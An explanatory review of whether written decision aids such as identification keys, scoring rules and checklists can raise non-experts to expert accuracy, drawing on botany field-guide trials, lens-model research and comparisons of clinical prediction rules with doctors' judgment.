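# Can written decision aids lift non-experts to expert accuracy?

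## What written aids are and how their effect is measured

A written aid is a fixed text, diagram, list or scoring rule that sets out what to look for in a case, or how to decide it. Botanists write identification keys for people who do not know the plants, medical researchers write scoring rules for nurses and junior doctors, and forensic laboratories write protocols for comparing fingerprints. They all try to put some of an expert's judgment on paper so that a non-expert (someone without the training or long practice the task normally requires) can get closer to the expert's accuracy. The simplest way to measure how much closer is to have non-experts with the aid and experts without it classify the same items.

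In the early 2000s, a forestry project led by the University of Oxford tested photo guides with villagers in the forest zone of south-west Ghana, many of whom could not read English. The villagers could name fewer than 5% of a set of forest trees from what they already knew, but 80% with a guide and 20 minutes' training, according to *Practical hints for user-friendly field guides*, a summary that Research Into Use wrote for a British development programme. *Empirical trials of plant field guides* (Hawthorne, Cable and Marshall, 2014) later put the second figure at 85%. Neither account gives an expert's score on the same trees, so we don't know how close the villagers came to expert accuracy. The team did have expert scores for a test in Cameroon, where local residents with picture guides correctly identified 46 to 56% of plants of the genus *Cola*, which are difficult to identify without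 flowers or fruit. Botanists in the United Kingdom correctly identified 82 to 93% of the same species.

### What each kind of aid leaves to its user

An identification key is a sequence of choices between described features (leaves opposite or alternate, petals four or five) that ends in the name of a species. The key's author has already decided the order of the choices and where each one leads, so the user only has to see which description fits. An illustrated guide leaves much more to the user, who looks through pictures for a match and has to decide which differences matter. Both formats cover only a few characteristics and do not fully account for variation within a species (McKibben and Frey, 2021, *Linking camera-trap data to taxonomy*).

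A checklist gives the user items to consider or confirm. It helps prevent omissions but leaves the user to decide how much weight each item deserves. A decision rule also specifies how to combine the items. For example, a rule might assign one point to each of four findings and call for an X-ray at two points or more, so the user only has to establish whether each finding is present. Forensic protocols typically specify the order of an examination, the features to compare and the wording of the conclusion, but the examiner still judges whether two marks agree closely enough. A rubric divides the quality of a piece of work into criteria, and someone must judge whether the work meets each one.

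These aids help with two different jobs, cue reading and cue combination. A cue is an observable feature that carries information about the answer. Cue reading means judging correctly whether, or how strongly, a cue is present in the case at hand, and cue combination means turning the cues into one answer. Keys and decision rules do nearly all of the combining for the user, while pictures help mainly with the reading.

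In *Towards more effective identification keys*, Wäldchen, Wittich and colleagues (2022) tested how accurately people read cues, without asking them to name the plants. They showed 484 people photographs of plants and asked them to pick the captioned pictogram that matched the leaf shape, flower type or another feature. Participants chose correctly 79% of the time. Novices scored 77.9%, and those who reported the most botanical experience scored 82.5%. Answers were 98% correct on whether a flower nodded or stood upright, but only 58% correct on the margin of the petals. Errors rose with the number of options.

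The difference of under five points between novices and experienced botanists grows when a key requires several choices in a row. Suppose that naming a plant took five such choices, that errors were independent, and that any single error led to a wrong name. Novices would then name the plant correctly 29% of the time and experienced botanists 38%. This model is pessimistic, because many keys offer only two options at each step, which makes errors rarer, and some computer-based keys tolerate a wrong answer or two. Still, it shows why a well-designed key can fail even when its users read most cues correctly.

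People can also read cues well but combine them badly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity. All the patients eventually died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The overall ratings were practically unrelated to survival time, but the coded features did predict it when a statistical formula combined them. Dawes concluded that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. If so, a decision rule should most help people who already read the cues well and do little for those who cannot. How far instructions can teach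 people to read cues has long been disputed.

### Scoring the answers

Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, an independent way to establish the right answer, such as a dissection, a biopsy or a known identity. To test whether people could tell two similar chipmunk species apart in photographs, McKibben and Frey photographed museum specimens already identified by body, skull and fur measurements. When no such standard exists, researchers often use expert opinion, which can be a poor substitute. In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018) had holders of British newt-survey licences sort and name pictures of newts. All of them identified the native species, but their agreement with one another was low, so a novice scored against any one of them could have correct answers marked wrong.

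For yes-or-no questions, a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error people make. Studies of medical tests therefore report measures such as sensitivity and specificity, according to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*. Sensitivity is the proportion of true cases that the user catches, and specificity is the proportion of non-cases that the user correctly clears. If ten moles in a hundred are malignant, a person who calls every mole harmless is 90% accurate, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. A list of warning signs can raise sensitivity and lower specificity simply because its users raise the alarm more often, without making them any better at telling cases from non-cases. In plant identification, Hawthorne and colleagues found that false positives were common among guide users, and they advise guide writers to discourage such errors.

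### The share of the gap closed

The measure that puts the non-expert, the aid and the expert on one scale is

share of the gap closed = (aided non-expert − unaided non-expert) ÷ (expert − unaided non-expert).

In an invented example, non-experts get 60% of items right without the aid and 75% with it, while experts get 90%. The aid adds 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, so it closes half the gap, a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the aid had no effect, 1 means its users matched the experts, and a negative value means the aid made its users less accurate.

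The figure depends heavily on which items went into the test. Suppose that half of the items in the example were easy and half hard. On the easy items the aid lifts non-experts from 80% to 98%, level with the experts. On the hard ones it lifts them from 40% to 52%, while experts score 82%. The averages come out at 60, 75 and 90, as before. Now keep everyone's ability fixed and change only the mix:

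| Share of easy items | Unaided | Aided | Expert | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 48% | 61.2% | 85.2% | 35% |

Real test sets vary at least this much. Hawthorne's final report on the Oxford project, *Comparison and development (in Grenada, Cameroon & Ghana) of tropical forest plant field guide formats*, gives 40 to 60% correct for difficult species groups with picture-only guides, and 70 to 80% where the species were more varied. The team also tested a section on rattans (climbing palms) with villagers, forest guards and park staff, but dropped the test as too easy because everyone scored 100%. Including it would have raised the guides' average score.

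Medical researchers call a related problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically show lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. One reason, according to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, is that the severity of a disease differs between populations and affects the chance of a positive result. A sensitivity figure is therefore incomplete without a description of the patients it was measured in.

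AI researchers call the same ratio "performance gap recovered" in experiments where a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. The weak model's score replaces the unaided non-expert's, and the score of a strong model trained on the true answers replaces the expert's. The ratio is invalid if the weak model outscores that ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes, and it becomes unstable well before that point. In one comparison in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model solved 11.4% of 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling model 19.6%. Ten problems equal two percentage points, so with a gap of 8.2 points, ten lucky or unlucky answers by the model under test would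 move the ratio by about 24 points. The ratio is therefore best reported with the three raw scores.

### Which comparisons to look for

The most basic requirement for measuring an aid's effect is an unaided control group, and studies often lack one. McKibben and Frey gave 15 students and field technicians a purpose-made chipmunk key and gave 19 others the best published descriptions. The key users identified 93.0% of the animals correctly, and the others 78.2%. This is good evidence that a careful key works better than a general field guide. But nobody took the test without an aid, so the study can't show how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the key closed. The Ghana project did test villagers beforehand, but they also received 20 minutes of training, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from the guide's.

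Experts should also be tested on the same items as novices. While developing the key, McKibben and Frey correctly identified 90.7% of their chipmunk photographs, slightly less than their novices later achieved. But each of their photographs showed only a third of a single view of the animal, while the novices saw three whole views, so the two percentages don't show that the key made students better than specialists.

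The measured gap also depends on the conditions under which the experts were tested. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms that they had earlier read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic. An artificial test that lowers expert scores narrows the gap and makes the aid look more effective. In the invented example, if experts score 80% in the laboratory and 90% at work, the same 15-point gain closes 75% of the first gap but only 50% of the second.

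Few studies also give the aid to experts, though that comparison best shows what the aid leaves out. The Cameroon botanists appear to have used the same picture guides as the local residents. If they did, the 36 or 37 points separating the two groups came from what the botanists already had, such as knowledge of which leaf features vary and practice in comparing specimens with pictures. Hawthorne and colleagues report that prior knowledge was generally below 22% across their three countries. If we take the middle of each range for the residents' and botanists' scores, the guides closed roughly 44% to 58% of the gap between prior knowledge and the score of a botanist who also had the guide.

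### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A finding of no significant difference between non-experts and experts does not always mean that the two are equally skilled, though readers tend to take it as a tie. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016), seven bumblebee experts and 40 non-experts judged whether pairs of field-guide illustrations showed one species or two. Every group scored between 54% and 57%, with no significant difference, yet the experts could name about 21 bumblebee species from memory and the non-experts, on average, fewer than one.

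Several things could have hidden the experts' skill. Only seven experts took part, and scores so close to guessing left little room for skill to show. The experts also had none of their usual resources, such as keys, reference collections, or the behaviour and flight season of a live bee. They answered "don't know" on 11% of trials, against less than 5% for the non-experts, and those answers earned no credit. When the experts did give an answer, they were right about 63% of the time, compared with 56 to 58% for the non-experts with a background in conservation.

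The small number of experts matters because a conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no difference but never in its favour (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* recommends asking instead whether any difference is too small to matter in practice. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a way to answer this with two one-sided tests. The researcher decides beforehand on the smallest difference worth caring about, say five percentage points, then uses one test to try to rule out that the non-experts are five or more points worse and the other to try to rule out that they are five or more points better. The researcher may call the groups equivalent only if both tests succeed, though for a written aid the first is usually the one of interest. With seven experts, 40 non-experts and a standard deviation of ten points in individual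 scores, the uncertainty on the difference would reach about seven points in either direction, so even identical averages could not exclude a five-point advantage for the experts.

### What different kinds of study can establish

Studies that score a decision rule and an expert on the same cases are most informative about how well each combines cues, because both can work from the same recorded findings. They don't show whether a novice could have collected those findings. Experiments that give novices a guide test reading the cues and combining them together. If the items are verified specimens, or faces and fingerprints of known origin, the correct answers are known, but the setting is artificial and there may be few experts. Experiments with diagnostic checklists can show whether an aid helps people who are already trained.

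Trials and field records from clinics and volunteer surveys show how people perform in ordinary work, where they skip steps and misread instructions, but these sources often have a weaker reference standard. Case studies of hands-on skill can show that a written procedure was not enough in a particular laboratory or operating theatre, but not how common such failures are. Other studies compare instructions written by experts with instructions written by AI models for the same task. Tests of model-written guidance for checking AI output most closely match the situation of an overseer, the person or weaker AI system that must judge whether a stronger system's output is right. Researchers can run these tests only on questions whose answers they already know, whereas an overseer may have to judge work that nobody else can check.

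## Theories of what can be put into written instructions

Since the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about how much of an expert's skill anyone can put into words. One tradition, rooted in philosophy, holds that skilled people rely on knowledge they cannot state, so written instructions always leave out something important. The other grew out of psychologists' comparisons of experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. Its supporters think much expert judgment depends on only a few cues, which a formula can combine more reliably than the expert does.

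### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell". His paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how. Polanyi explained this by separating what we attend to from what we rely on while doing so. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. Instructions that draw attention to the parts of a skill can therefore disrupt performance, at least until the learner has put the parts back together.

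Polanyi thought that people recognise a face, a disease or a species in much the same way. Almost any description of a person would fit millions of others, yet we can pick that person out at a glance. He concluded that medical students and taxonomists can learn to identify diseases and species only by practising under a teacher. If so, a beginner using a botanical key should identify plants much less accurately than a botanist.

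He conceded that researchers can sometimes find out what a skilled person relies on. In one experiment he cites, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. The participants came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which ones these were, they picked the wrong ones. Once someone had identified the right syllables, people could easily notice them. An expert's failure to name a cue therefore doesn't show that nobody can name it.

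But Polanyi also argued that written instructions cannot fully define their own terms. A teacher ultimately has to point at examples, and the pupil must work out what they have in common. Working this out can be hard. In the plant study by Wäldchen and colleagues, people often misjudged petal margins even with captioned pictograms in front of them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, developed a related theory of training. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) calls the stages novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver follows rules based on things anyone can observe, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reads 10, and stalls when he applies that rule on a hill. An advanced beginner also listens for an engine that is racing or straining, which people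 learn from examples because no list of features captures the sound. A competent driver notices so much that he has to choose what to attend to, and no manual can list the right choices because there are more situations than anyone can name. A proficient driver feels that the car is taking a bend too fast but still has to decide what to do, whereas an expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

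In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that rules help people reach a basic level of skill but not advance beyond it. They also warned that elaborate training aids might improve performance at one stage while holding trainees back from the next.

The brothers' evidence consists mostly of descriptions by pilots, chess players and a jazz pianist of how their work felt as they improved. They defended this choice by arguing that laboratory experiments remove the familiar context on which skill depends. They also ran one small test, in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out at about one a second, and more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players need little deliberate analysis, but it can't show that a written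 procedure would do worse than they do.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or because an expert doesn't realise what the novice needs to hear, as often happened among the laser builders Collins studied. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from sharing a society's standards. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee".

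All three kinds feel alike to a learner, so a novice who fails with a set of instructions usually can't tell which is missing. The writer should probably suspect the relational kind first, since better interviewing can supply it. For example, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and a colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein do not say how accurate the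 new nurses became.

### A few cues and a simple formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical models, and the models were more accurate in almost every case. Most of the models used a linear formula, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes later showed that such formulas can predict well even when the weights are far from optimal.

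The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies Dawes discusses. The "model of the judge" is a linear formula fitted to the judge's own predictions, so it contains no information about the true outcomes. Dawes and a colleague tested random weights by fixing only the direction of each cue (higher test scores should mean better grades, for example) and averaging the results of 10,000 random sets of weights.

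| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, by Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, by Oregon graduate students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

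The equal-weights formula predicted more accurately than the judges in all four comparisons. These comparisons aren't entirely fair to experts, because graduate students made the predictions in two of them and the committee's figure rests on only 23 applicants. The clinical psychologists were a better test, and only five of the 29 outperformed the formula.

Weights matter so little because formulas that count each cue in the same direction tend to give similar scores. If two cues X and Y are uncorrelated and measured on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Someone writing a decision rule therefore mainly has to know which cues count and in which direction, and Dawes thought experts do this well.

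In the 1970s, two researchers divided the work in this way to settle a dispute over police ammunition in Denver. Ballistics experts rated each bullet for its power to stop an attacker, its risk of serious injury and its danger to bystanders, and the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to another, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. Here, too, most of the useful information came from the experts' ratings.

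The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study rules that are simpler still. A fast-and-frugal tree consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question ends the process. In a tree for deciding whether to drive a car, the first question might be whether the brake warning light is on. If it is, the driver decides not to drive without considering the remaining questions, whereas in a linear formula reassuring answers to those questions could outweigh the warning. According to CRAN, the archive that distributes a program for building such trees, their accuracy on new cases is competitive with that of more complex methods such as logistic regression and random forests. Simplicity may also make people more willing to use a rule. Clinicians often resist standard decision models, and Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller (2026) argue in *Fast-and-frugal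 decision trees for clinicians* that this resistance can be well justified.

### What consistency can add

A model can beat the very person it imitates because people are inconsistent. They give different answers to the same case on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same one. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised and others put into mathematical form in 1964, shows how much this matters. Researchers fit one linear formula that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judge's answers from the same cues. They then compare the two:

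r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth.
- Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, so it measures how predictable the task is from these cues.
- Rs is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's answers, and it serves as the measure of consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
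- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive when the judge makes good use of something the formulas miss, such as an unlisted cue or a telling combination of cues.

Suppose that G is 0.9, Re is 0.8 and C is zero. A judge with a consistency (Rs) of 0.6 achieves a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.43. If the same judge applied the same weights with perfect consistency, the correlation would rise to 0.72. The judge can achieve this whole gain by strictly following a written rule that states those weights, without learning anything new about the task.

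When a judge follows such a rule, Rs is 1 and the last term of the equation disappears, so anything true that the judge noticed outside the formula is lost. With the same G and Re, a judge whose consistency is 0.6 would need a C above 0.6 to do better than the rule, while a judge whose consistency is 0.9 would need a C above only about 0.28. Experts who are already consistent and know something the rule leaves out may therefore do worse if they follow it.

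In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected lens model results from 259 task settings. The average correlation between judgments and the truth was 0.55. The product of G and Re, which estimates what the judges would achieve with perfect consistency, averaged 0.64. Experts were more consistent than novices but weighted the cues no better once the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts seemed to use some information that the formulas missed.

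These averages have weaknesses. A judge who followed a non-linear rule would look inconsistent, because Rs measures only how well a linear formula fits. According to *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, earlier summaries of lens model research also failed to correct properly for measurement error. Still, the finding that models of judges tend to outperform the judges doesn't depend on this one analysis. For 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists in the table, the model outperformed the person.

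Karelaia and Hogarth also found that when people were learning a task, telling them how the cues related to the truth helped more than telling them whether they had been right or describing their own habits of judgment. A written aid supplies the first kind of information.

In most of the laboratory tasks, however, the experimenter gave participants the cue values. In tasks with more than three cues, people who had to work out the values achieved an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for those who were given them. These were different tasks with different people, so the gap may have other causes. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that working out the cue values may itself be the key to high performance, and they found that models had a smaller advantage over judges who did so.

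### What reading errors take away

Suppose that a single yes-or-no cue gives the right answer with probability v, and that a user reads the cue correctly with probability q. The user is right when the cue and the reading are both right, or when two errors cancel out. If the errors are independent,

accuracy = vq + (1 − v)(1 − q).

With a perfect cue, v is 1 and accuracy equals q, so a rule that is never wrong is only as accurate as its user's reading of the cue. If users read the cue correctly 70% of the time, improving the cue's accuracy from 90% to 100% raises their accuracy only from 66% to 70%. If the cue stays at 90% and training improves their reading from 70% to 90%, their accuracy rises from 66% to 82%.

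In a long identification key, even rare reading errors add up. A user who makes ten choices, each with 95% accuracy and independent errors, reaches the right name only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To be right 95% of the time, the user would need about 99.5% accuracy on each choice. Real users do somewhat better than this if they notice that the final description doesn't fit and go back. Ten two-way choices can separate at most 1,024 species, and each doubling of that number requires at least one more choice.

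Misreadings cause fewer wrong answers with a scoring rule than with a key. Suppose a rule answers yes when at least three of five findings are present, and a user reads each finding correctly 90% of the time. If all five are present, the user gets the right answer 99% of the time, because one or two misreadings don't change the result. With the same reading accuracy, a five-step key would give the right name only 59% of the time. The scoring rule's advantage shrinks in borderline cases. When exactly three findings are present, it gives the right answer about 78% of the time.

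### Whether chicken sexers are special

Philosophers and psychologists often cite chicken sexers as proof that some cue reading cannot be put into words. These workers sort around 1,000 day-old chicks an hour, and many say they often have no idea how they decide. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), argues that this is not unusual, since nobody can say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. For Horsey, the puzzle is why chicken sexing takes so long to learn when people learn to recognise chairs and tigers without trying.

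Horsey also argues that fast recognition still depends on separate cues, even when people feel they are taking in the whole at once. His best evidence comes from reading. Practised readers believe they recognise whole words at a glance, but when psychologists asked whether a word on a screen named a flower, people often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing. This shows that people can be wrong about how they recognise things, but Horsey extends it to chicken sexers by analogy. An experiment in which novices sexed chicks with a short written guide tests the idea more directly.

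Horsey argues that people learn to use a cue automatically once they have seen many examples while paying attention to the right feature. We attend to the right features of faces and animals without instruction, but in chick sexing someone has to point them out. A book can also point out features, for example by telling a birdwatcher that a marsh tit lacks the distinct wing patch of the almost identical willow tit. The reader can use this at once by deliberately checking for the patch, but needs practice to become fast. If Horsey is right, a written aid can shorten an apprenticeship considerably even where it can't replace one.

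### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Klein studied how experienced fire commanders make good decisions without comparing options. They set out to write about their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what people can observe and what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

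Nurses and fire commanders often meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks do not, because any public information that could predict a share price would already have changed it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so his hunches came true because he was spreading the disease himself.

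Confidence does not show whether the conditions for skill hold, since people can feel sure of their judgments in fields where nobody has any skill. Anyone turning expert judgment into a written aid should therefore look at the expert's record and at the field. Where cues are weak, experts may be little better than novices. Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The gap between novice and expert may then be too small for closing it to matter, but a statistical rule can still beat both groups by using weak cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein add that building such a rule requires a trustworthy list of cues, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change soon.

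### What the theories predict

In both traditions, a person still has to read the cues. Polanyi thought people could learn to do this only through practice, and Dawes needed someone to code the cues before a formula could add them up. If Dawes is right about combining cues, a decision rule should help people who already read them well match or outperform unaided experts. On the Dreyfus theory, novices using the rule should improve quickly at first but remain less accurate than experts, who should gain nothing from it. Collins's account suggests that writers can keep narrowing the gap by watching where novices fail and adding what the instructions left out, until only differences in bodily skill and shared standards remain.

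The theories imply that aids should help most when the cues are few, have names and are easy to see. However, Karelaia and Hogarth found that people weight cues less well when there are more than three. A scoring rule does the adding for its users, so it should help more in those cases, provided that they can read every cue. Aids should help least when the skill lies in reading the cue, as when a doctor listens for a faint heart murmur or an examiner decides whether two blurred fingerprints match.

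## Studies that score a rule and an expert on the same cases

The most direct way to test whether a formula can match an expert's judgment is to give both the same cases. In 2008, for example, Kline and colleagues studied 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors recorded their findings and estimated each patient's chance of having a clot. Researchers then applied a decision rule to the same findings. Scans, medical records and six weeks of follow-up showed which patients had a clot. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) include this study in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*.

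When the rule matches or beats the expert in such a study, this shows that someone has written down how to combine the findings, but not that a non-expert could collect them.

### Meehl's challenge

Meehl's 1954 review favoured formulas, but Meehl, himself a psychotherapist, thought clinicians had something to offer. In a later address, he said that therapists have powers almost nothing else could duplicate, because a therapist is the same kind of organism as the client. However, he didn't expect those powers to help with prediction.

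Later studies mostly supported Meehl's conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 136 studies, and clinicians did better in no more than 5% of them. So even on the count most favourable to formulas, the two performed about equally well in about half the studies. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners also favoured formulas, by 13% in its most stringent sample.

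Formulas seldom do worse than experts in these studies. That finding is more secure than the claim that formulas do better, which people often cite this research to prove. For a written aid, matching experts is nearly as good as beating them, since the aim is to bring other people up to the expert's level.

### What the medical reviews found

Reviews of medical decision rules are much less favourable to formulas. Sanders and colleagues found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a rule and clinicians. They looked at two things: how many patients each method cleared of the disease, and how many of the cleared patients actually had it. In no comparison did a rule do better on both. Their counts can be regrouped as follows:

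| Result on the two measures | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rule better on one, no worse on the other | 9 |
| No clear difference on either | 17 |
| Rule better on one, clinicians better on the other | 4 |
| Clinicians better on at least one, no worse on the other | 16 |

"No worse" here means only that a statistical test found no significant difference. In a study of 80 children with ankle or foot injuries, the Ottawa ankle rules, which are used to decide who needs an X-ray, caught all 17 fractures, while the doctors caught 11. But the rules cleared only 24% of the children, compared with 68% for the doctors. With so few children, the difference in missed fractures among those cleared was not significant, so this study is in the bottom row of the table as a win for the doctors, though most parents would probably see a trade-off.

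Researchers often don't make the comparison at all. In *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017) reviewed the research articles that *Annals of Emergency Medicine* published from 1998 to 2015. They found 171 that evaluated an aid to doctors' decisions, but found a comparison with unaided physicians for only 21. The aid did better in two of these (10%). The physicians did better in six (29%), and the other 13 showed no clear difference, according to the magazine ACEP Now (2018). One of the two aids that did better was the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which doctors use to decide who needs a neck scan after an injury. The other, a neural network for patients with chest pain, is not a written aid. Only 48 of the 171 articles concerned formal decision instruments, and many of the rest evaluated simple laboratory tests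 or scans.

Models and clinicians predict what will happen to patients about equally well. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies using the AUC, which is the chance that a patient who goes on to have the outcome received a higher risk estimate than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. The models did better in 31 of 124 comparisons and the clinicians in 35, with no significant difference in the other 58. The reviewers judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, so the evidence is weak.

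The models did have one advantage, which was better calibration. When risk estimates are well calibrated, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. The models were better calibrated than clinicians in all four studies that compared them on this. But *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) found no significant difference in calibration between clinical judgment and five warning scores.

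Doctors looked better than decision rules in a 2019 meta-analysis of 16 studies of respiratory infections. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease by the odds in patients without it. For pneumonia in adults, the ratio was 14.2 for doctors' overall impressions and 7.2 for a decision rule. For bacterial sinusitis, it was 13.0 for doctors and 5.9 for a rule. For streptococcal throat infection, it was 4.6 for doctors, 4.2 for a rule used in adults and 2.5 for the same rule in children. However, the figures for doctors and rules came largely from different groups of patients, which could explain part of the gap. Both methods missed about half the pneumonia cases.

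### How a cautious rule can seem more accurate

Sanders and colleagues think most of the trade-offs they found arose because rules and doctors had different thresholds for calling a patient ill. In the pulmonary embolism study, for example, the PERC rule clears a patient only if the patient has none of its listed warning signs. The researchers counted a doctor as clearing a patient if the doctor put the chance of a clot below 15%.

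| | Doctors | PERC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot whom the method caught | 71% | 96% |
| Patients without a clot whom it cleared | 69% | 25% |
| Share of all patients cleared | 67% | 24% |
| Share of cleared patients who had a clot | 3.0% | 1.3% |

Of the 561 patients with a clot, the doctors missed about 160 and the rule missed about 25. But the rule flagged about 3,500 more patients than the doctors did, or roughly 25 for each extra clot it caught.

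A standard model from signal detection theory can estimate how well the doctors would have done if they had been as cautious as the rule. It assumes that the doctors' suspicion follows a bell curve among patients with a clot and another of the same width among patients without one. The doctors caught 71% of the first group and cleared 69% of the second, which puts the centers of the two curves 1.05 standard deviations apart. If the doctors had lowered their threshold until they cleared only 25% of the patients without a clot, as the rule did, they would have caught 96% of the clots, the same as the rule. If the model is roughly right, the rule was no better than the doctors at telling the two groups apart, and it missed fewer clots only because it flagged more people.

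The same effect probably explains part of the Canadian C-Spine Rule's advantage over physicians. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, Morgenstern (2023), an emergency physician, cites a study in which the rule caught 100% of neck injuries and cleared 44% of uninjured patients. The physicians caught 92% and cleared 54%, but only because the researchers counted any estimated risk below 5% as a decision to clear the patient. Many doctors would still order a scan at a 5% risk. The rule also had a somewhat better AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold, so caution doesn't explain the whole result.

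Doctors' thresholds also change with the setting. In two of the three ankle studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, following the Ottawa rules would have meant X-raying many more patients than the doctors said they would. Yet in a randomised trial in France, 99.6% of patients had an X-ray when emergency physicians decided without the rules, compared with 79% when they applied them. The doctors in the ankle studies may have been more willing to say that a patient didn't need an X-ray because they knew that most or all of the patients would have one anyway.

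### Why the two literatures disagree

Medical models and clinicians have almost the same median AUC, whereas Grove and colleagues found a clear advantage for formulas. Different thresholds can't explain this discrepancy, though they can explain why a rule that looks better on one measure looks worse on another.

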